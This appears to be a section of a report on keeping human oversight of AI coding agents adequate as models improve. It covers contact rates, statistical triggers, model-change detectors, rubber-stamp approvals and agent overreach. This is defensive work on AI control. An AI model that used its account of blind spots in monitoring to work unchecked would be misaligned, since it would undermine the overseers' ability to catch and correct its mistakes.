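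The experiment probably overstates how alert people would be with a good agent, since four of every six tasks contained a defect. It also suggests that people can learn to check agents better. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but found the defect more often when they did. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

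A clearer display may help less than designers hope. According to a NASA presentation, transparency can reduce the problems people have when automation fails. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a version of this idea with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps. The other also showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

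Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the fuller display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the fuller display and 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside each requirement may have contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent wrongly classified a requirement as met.

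### Fewer mistakes over longer stretches

Suppose a maintainer who checks the agent's work always finds every mistake in it. The company could still be worse off with longer stretches between checks, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. In the example below, the stronger model makes a fifth as many unnoticed mistakes per action but works five times as long before anyone checks. For simplicity, each model's stretches are all the same length.

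| | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed mistakes per action | 1% | 0.2% |
| Actions before someone looks | 20 | 100 |
| Mistakes per stretch | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistakes per 10,000 actions | 100 | 20 |
| Average further actions after a mistake | About 10 | About 50 |

Each stretch of work between human contacts is five times as long, but the agent makes mistakes at one-fifth the rate, so the number of mistakes per stretch is unchanged. A maintainer who checks at the end of a stretch is as likely as before to find a mistake, but has to search through five times as much work.

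Over 10,000 actions, the stronger model makes 20 mistakes and the weaker model makes 100. However, each of the stronger model's mistakes is followed by 50 actions that may depend on it, compared with 10 for the weaker model. If the harm from a mistake rises in proportion to the number of later actions, the total harm is the same for both models.

The effort needed to undo a mistake may not rise in proportion to the number of actions that follow it. If the company can undo any mistake with one command, the stronger model cuts the total effort by 80%, because it makes a fifth as many mistakes. But later changes may depend on one another and become harder to untangle as they accumulate. If the effort grows with the square of the number of later actions, each of the stronger model's mistakes takes 25 times as much effort to undo, because five times as many actions follow it, and the total is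 five times as high.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how much work the agent does. The original model makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 actions a week, while the stronger one makes 24 in 12,000.

Longer stretches without human contact matter most when a maintainer can't undo an action. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard analysis from other industries to a fictional AI developer that uses its own coding agents. They found that delays in monitoring can make an otherwise sound intervention useless. They questioned, for example, a 30-minute delay between an action and its review. In that time, an agent would take 300 actions at six seconds each, or 1,800 at one second each.

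Carlucci and colleagues consider a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual autonomy a hazard in itself, and would require safeguards to match or exceed that autonomy at all times. By that standard, the maintenance company has a problem as soon as the agent's stretches of work between human contacts become longer than the company's maintainers can follow.

### What the safety case relies on

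The company argues that a maintainer will notice a mistake before it grows, so its safety case relies on checks. Yet its evidence is a count of all contacts, most of which were repairs. At the rates in the earlier example, 2,000 actions by the original model would have led to 60 failures, 30 questions and 10 interruptions.

Suppose the company asks its maintainers and learns that they read the agent's recent work in a third of the failures and questions, and in all of the interruptions. Then only 40 of those 100 contacts included a check of the work, or one every 50 actions. Even before the upgrade, it was misleading to assume that a maintainer saw the work every 20 actions.

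The stronger model would have 20 contacts over the same number of actions, 16 of them failures or questions. If maintainers kept the same habits, about nine of the 20 would be checks, or roughly one every 220 actions. The company would therefore lose more than three-quarters of its checks, even though nearly all the lost contacts would be repairs.

The company could replace these human contacts with a scheduled review every 50 actions, whether or not anything had failed. Repairs could then become rarer as the model improves without affecting the argument. Like a cap on actions, such reviews would often interrupt the agent unnecessarily, so the company might reasonably schedule fewer for changes it can easily undo and more for those it can't.

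The company would also need to know what share of mistakes a review catches. It could occasionally plant a harmless mistake in a copy of the agent's work and record whether the maintainer finds it, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If maintainers found only four in ten, roughly the rate at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed silent defects, reviewing every 50 actions would still leave most such mistakes for the release check. If the same people do that check in the same way, they may well miss those mistakes again.

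## Whether a behavior-based trigger would fire correctly and in time

After the maintenance company decides which contacts count as checks, it has to distinguish a real drop in checks from a quiet week. Until it can, the agent keeps working under a safety argument that may no longer hold.

### How many actions a test needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether the chance of contact per action has fallen from p₀ to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. If every action is equally likely to lead to a contact, whatever happened before it, the number of actions needed is roughly

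n = [(1.64√p₀ + 0.84√p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constants come from the normal distribution, with 1.64 setting the false alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. For a fall from 5% to 1%, n is (0.367 + 0.084)² / 0.04², or about 130.

In 130 actions, the original model would have 6.5 contacts on average and the stronger one 1.3. If the company raises an alarm at two contacts or fewer, it will detect the stronger model about 86% of the time and raise a false alarm about the original about 4% of the time.

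| Fall in contacts per 100 actions | Actions needed at a 5% false-alarm rate | Actions needed at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 130 | 380 |
| 5 to 1.7 (one every 60 actions) | 200 | 580 |
| 5 to 4 | 2,900 | 7,400 |
| 2 to 0.45 (checks only) | 350 | 1,000 |

The last row uses the earlier estimate that checks would fall from one every 50 actions to one every 220. Checks are rarer than contacts in general, so the company needs to observe more actions to notice the drop.

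An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week takes 200 in a few hours. Detecting the fall from 5 to 4 contacts per 100 actions would take about two days at that rate, or six weeks for an agent that takes only 500 actions a week. At 4 contacts per 100 actions, the agent averages 25 actions between contacts, which was the most a maintainer could follow and undo in the earlier example, so the delay is less worrying than it looks.

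Real contacts cluster in difficult jobs, so they aren't independent. If clustering triples the variance of the count, the company needs three times as many actions. If it ignores the clustering and keeps its old threshold, its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 17%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones. A small company could more easily count contacts by job and use its old logs to see how much the counts normally vary.

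The indicator proposed earlier, fewer than 4 contacts per 100 actions over the last 2,000 actions, would react more slowly than it appears to in the table. Just after an upgrade, the old model has taken nearly all of those 2,000 actions. If the new model makes contact every 60 actions, the combined rate would drop below 4 only after the new model has taken about 600 actions. At the illustrative rate of one unnoticed mistake per 500 actions, the agent would make one or two such mistakes before the indicator fired. A limited first release would keep those mistakes to a small share of the company's jobs.

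### What repeated checking does to false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the company tests every week and nothing changes all year, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm and should expect two or three. If it tests five indicators each week, it should expect about 13. Maintainers who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

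*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so they aren't valid for a manager who looks at the log every morning and acts on the first low number. The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a week, it is about 5% over a year. The last column of the table shows how many extra actions this stricter threshold requires.

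The company could instead keep a running score that starts at 1. Each action without a contact multiplies the score by 1.035, because such an action is 3.5% more likely when contacts come every 60 actions than when they come every 20. Each contact divides the score by three. If the rate is still one contact every 20 actions, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, however often the company checks it. If the rate has fallen to one in 60, the score reaches 20 after about 190 actions on average.

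But the score shrinks toward zero while the old rate holds, and after a few months of this it would take far too long to recover. The company can restart the score at 1 whenever it installs a new model. To catch unannounced changes, it can keep the score from ever falling below 1, though false alarms then become possible again. With an alarm threshold of one million, false alarms would occur on average at most once per million actions, which is about two years' work at 10,000 actions a week. The company would notice the fall to one in 60 after about 890 actions.

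These guarantees also assume that the company knows how contacts behave when nothing is wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method, E-valuator, which updates a score after each step of an agent's run to predict whether the run will fail. Its exact threshold is cautious and can miss failures. A threshold fitted to past runs catches more failures but has a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

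### Changes that an average conceals

In Claude Code, almost all the growth was in the longest 0.1% of turns. An agent with 200 turns a day averages only one that long every five days. Even if those turns doubled from 150 to 300 actions, the average turn would lengthen by only 0.15 actions.

The company could count the stretches longer than 150 actions, but it would have to wait for enough of them. At 200 stretches a day, a test like the one above would need about two weeks of data if their share tripled from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, and about six weeks if it doubled.

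A single extreme stretch can be more informative than the count. If every action had a 5% chance of contact, about one stretch in five million would reach 300 actions, so even one would be strong evidence that something had changed. The evidence is weaker in practice because some easy jobs rarely need a person and produce long stretches under any model, but it still supports the earlier proposal to review every very long stretch in full.

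An average can also stay the same while the work behind it changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A test of the approval rate would not detect the change. The maintenance agent could similarly keep the same contact rate while its questions shifted from risky changes to formatting.

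### What the records fail to measure

Elapsed time depends on speed, which can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If a turn's duration depended only on output speed, a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes in this mode.

Because Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, it samples individual actions, which gives more weight to agents that take many actions per job. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, however, used Claude Code's telemetry to define a turn as the agent's activity between two human inputs, then grouped turns into sessions and combined them with GitHub data. Jellyfish is a vendor, but its method shows that an outside firm can reconstruct sessions if the customer shares the records.

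Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Such errors inflate the number of contacts and also make a fall in contacts harder to detect. Suppose a classifier wrongly detects a person in 10% of the actions that had none. A true fall from 5 to 1 contacts per 100 actions would then look like a fall from 14.5 to 10.9, and the company would need more than four times as many actions to detect it. A direct log avoids this problem for contacts inside the agent's own scaffold.

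A reviewer or another model may still need to make some judgments, such as whether a maintainer really examined the work. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that a language model used as a judge may apply its instructions inconsistently, adding instability to an agent that is already unpredictable. The paper's system instead converts the agent's steps into a graph and uses fixed algorithms to look for drift.

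A change of reviewer can look like a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored sessions of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. When a stricter reviewer joined, the average score stayed flat even though the agent was improving. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 the agent improved by over five months. Zhang and Esposito found this out only because the reviewers' work overlapped. They treat a new version of a model judge as a new reviewer. A company that upgrades its agent and its classifier on the same day should therefore run the old classifier alongside the new one for a while.

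### New work and new users

The contact rate may also fall because the work changes. If half of the maintenance agent's actions shift to simple documentation jobs, with 2 contacts per 100 actions, while the rest stay at 5, the overall rate falls to 3.5 and the alarm goes off. The agent still behaves as before on each kind of job. In one sense the alarm is correct, because a maintainer no longer sees the work every 20 actions. But the company may be able to fix the argument in an afternoon by treating documentation separately.

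New users can push the rate the other way. If the company hires several cautious maintainers who interrupt often, their interruptions may hide how rarely their experienced colleagues now look. Zhang and Esposito had this problem with job applicants. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% during their study, and they couldn't rule out that changes in who was interviewed explained part of the trend.

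The baseline also depends on when it is measured. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of an agent for materials research, distinguishes corrections that people make once and then build into the system from the oversight that every run needs. If 2 of the maintenance company's original 5 contacts per 100 actions were one-time corrections, the rate would fall to 3 as the team finished setting up the agent, without any loss of oversight. The company should leave these one-time corrections out of its baseline.

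The software around the model, or scaffold, can also lower the rate. In a live test of *Wink* (2026), a system that detects a coding agent's missteps and helps it recover, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. The maintenance company would need about 70,000 actions to detect a fall that small in contacts per action, so it would do better to record the change to the scaffold.

### Contacts that are recorded but empty

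A company that wants to avoid reassessments could make the agent ask "Continue?" every 25 actions. The maintainers would click yes, and the log would record at least 4 contacts per 100 actions indefinitely. This could also happen unintentionally, if a manager adds the prompt in good faith and the maintainers stop reading it within a month.

The evidence on approval suggests this would happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concluded from interviews that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide.

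In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose classifying an agent by what its approvers do. If the settings require a person to approve every important action, but the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent gets the higher autonomy rating given to agents that work alone and ask for help. They would look at how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal, among other evidence. They would also plant harmless mistakes, much as suggested earlier for the maintenance company, and intercept them before they took effect.

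Approval times and rejection rates are easy to collect but easy to fake, since a maintainer can wait ten seconds before clicking. The catch rate for planted mistakes is harder to fake. If maintainers used to catch 60% of planted mistakes, the company would need to plant about 20 to detect a fall to 30% with the error rates used above. At two a week, that takes ten weeks, so planted mistakes can confirm that contacts involve real checking, but they are too slow to give early warning.

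### What detectors have achieved so far

The best-measured tools detect changes in the model, not in the agent's behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities it assigns to possible next words with earlier ones. The method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

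They used it to monitor 189 public services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 services run by OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only on services that reveal probabilities, which 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output. It looks for inputs on which two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which word is more likely. The method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, and eight appeared to change. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. *You've Changed*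 (2025) also detects model changes, using a standard statistical test on ordinary generated text.

Such a detector can alert the maintenance company to an unannounced model, but the alert doesn't show whether contacts will fall. The detectors can pick up a single step of further training, which might not affect the agent's work.

The published evidence on detection rates is more limited for agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) summarizes each run as a "fingerprint" of features such as the tools used and the depth of reasoning. In tests with five models on three kinds of task, fingerprints detected 86% of changes in cases where pass-or-fail results detected none. This is encouraging for the maintenance company, whose new model passes more tests but behaves quite differently. However, the 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, about three cents each, so they were probably much simpler than real maintenance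 jobs.

Marín and Chaudhary adjust RiskGate's thresholds to limit false alarms when it monitors several streams of data, but the system is still untested. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift typically began after 73 interactions. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) calculates a drift score for coding agents by comparing users' prompts with reference texts, and the score's accuracy depended mainly on which texts the developers chose. None of these systems has a published detection rate for a fall in human contacts.

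The interview agent gives the best field evidence on timing. Its developers logged three releases between March and August 2026, but its measured reliability changed as much between releases as across them. A trigger based on the release log would have missed the changes between releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer have ruled out a change as large as the one from its biggest release. The plausible range is one to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained change came from one jump in late May. Their study measured interview quality, not autonomy, so five weeks is at most a rough guide for other agents.

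### Four cases

The table compares the three triggers, assuming that the model version is on the company's list of settings.

| Case | Change of settings | Rise in measured capability | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new model. | Fires before the switch. Misses how the agent's behavior will change. | Fires when test results arrive, if they cross the threshold. Misses how often the model asks questions. | Fires after a few hundred actions, if contacts fall sharply. Misses the long stretches before then. |
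| The model changes without notice. | Doesn't fire. | Fires at the next scheduled test, if the company runs one. Misses the period before it. | Fires as in the first case. Misses the cause. |
| Maintainers come to trust the same model more. | Fires only if they loosen a rule or exceed a set job size. Misses changes in habits. | Doesn't fire. Misses the change completely. | Fires after weeks or months. Misses the change if the baseline moves with it. |
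| A stronger model arrives, but a person still approves every action. | Fires before the switch. Misses whether people read what they approve. | Fires if results cross the threshold. Misses the same thing. | Doesn't fire on contacts. Misses new abilities and careless approval. |

In the second case, only the behavior trigger doesn't depend on someone knowing about the model. A simple change detector would largely solve this problem for the other two triggers by prompting someone to update the register or run the capability test.

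Growing trust is harder for a trigger to catch because no single week looks unusual. If contacts fall by 3% a week from 5 per 100 actions, they reach 4 after about seven weeks and 1 after a year, which is as large a fall as the stronger model caused. An alarm set at 20% below the previous four weeks' average might not go off for months, because each week would be only about 7% below that average. The company has to compare the rate with the fixed number in its safety case instead.

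When a person approves every action, a maintainer still sees the work every 20 actions, so the behavior trigger correctly does not fire for that premise. But it also would not fire for premises that need a capability test, such as the premise that the model cannot break out of its container. Only the other two triggers would prompt someone to run that test.

A stronger model may also put more into each action, such as a long script that does the work of 30 separate commands. The maintainer then approves one action and may understand little of it. In the experiments in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted to review, depending on how the researchers had set up permissions. Requiring approval for every action therefore limits realized autonomy less than it appears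 to.

### A short check first, then a full reassessment if needed

Each trigger covers some of the others' gaps, so the company could combine them. A model change, whether announced or detected, would prompt a short check. The company would then decide whether to redo the safety argument based on the agent's behavior, first in the check and then in use. Chauvin and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement for their 2025 detector, which they see as an alarm that takes few resources to run and leads to a closer investigation.

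The short check could use the 50 past jobs described earlier. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions. If the old model finished 20 of the 50 jobs with at most one contact and the new one finishes 35, the company should expect longer stretches between contacts. At 30 actions per job, the check would cover 1,500 actions, which is enough to detect a fall to one contact per 60 actions but not a fall from 5 to 4 contacts per 100 actions.

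The check shouldn't try to detect small differences in quality. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of a benchmark with each agent, and detecting one point takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on a smaller and a larger version of the same model. The larger one was better on average, but confirming the difference would take about 21 runs, and a single run of each favored the smaller one 28% of the time. A company that ran its test once might therefore conclude that a better model was worse.

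Bhardwaj assumes that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15. At that price, running the 50 jobs would cost $250 to $750 per check, or $4,500 to $13,500 for 18 updates a year. Detecting a ten-point drop in success on each of 50 kinds of job would take about 100 runs of each kind, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per update. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the answer is clear, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, but even with that saving, few companies would pay for the larger test 18 times a year.

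Staff time may matter more. If a full reassessment takes ten working days and a short check takes half a day, fully reassessing after all 18 updates would take 180 days a year. If only three updates changed behavior enough to require a full reassessment, the combined design would take 39 days, with 30 for those reassessments and nine for a short check after every update. The company would also have to pay for monitoring between updates. Partnership on AI warns that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Counting contacts in a log is far cheaper, but having another model judge every action could well cost nearly that much.

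The design fails if the company monitors behavior only after a model change, because it would miss growing trust. A fall in contacts has to be able to trigger a reassessment at any time. The short check also has to test the premises about capability, and any failure should trigger a reassessment even if contacts haven't changed.

An expiry date would help with slow changes that neither part catches. Hsu and colleagues give each assurance document an expiry date and a list of changes that would end its validity sooner, including changes to the model that could alter tested behavior. They want the process to distinguish between changes that void the document, changes that need only a partial retest, and changes that don't matter. They also mention a stricter option, in which the document lapses unless someone confirms it with fresh evidence every set number of days.

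Different parties hold the data for all this. The provider knows when it changed the model, and the deployer knows who reviewed the work and what they found. If the maintenance company buys its agent as a finished product, the vendor may hold the record of each action. The combined design therefore needs the provider to report the exact model version with every response, and the vendor to let its customers export complete sessions. These records also show how carefully each maintainer works. The company should decide in advance who may see them, because maintainers who fear a reprimand for approving too quickly will soon learn to make their approvals look careful.

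Someone outside the team that uses the agent should be able to check the figures, because that team has the most to gain from a generous definition of a contact. In the most demanding version of Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an independent assessor runs the tests and either receives the evidence or works on the company's premises. That would be excessive for an agent that updates ordinary components, but the deployer's own log is probably not enough for an agent that can release code to a bank's payment system.
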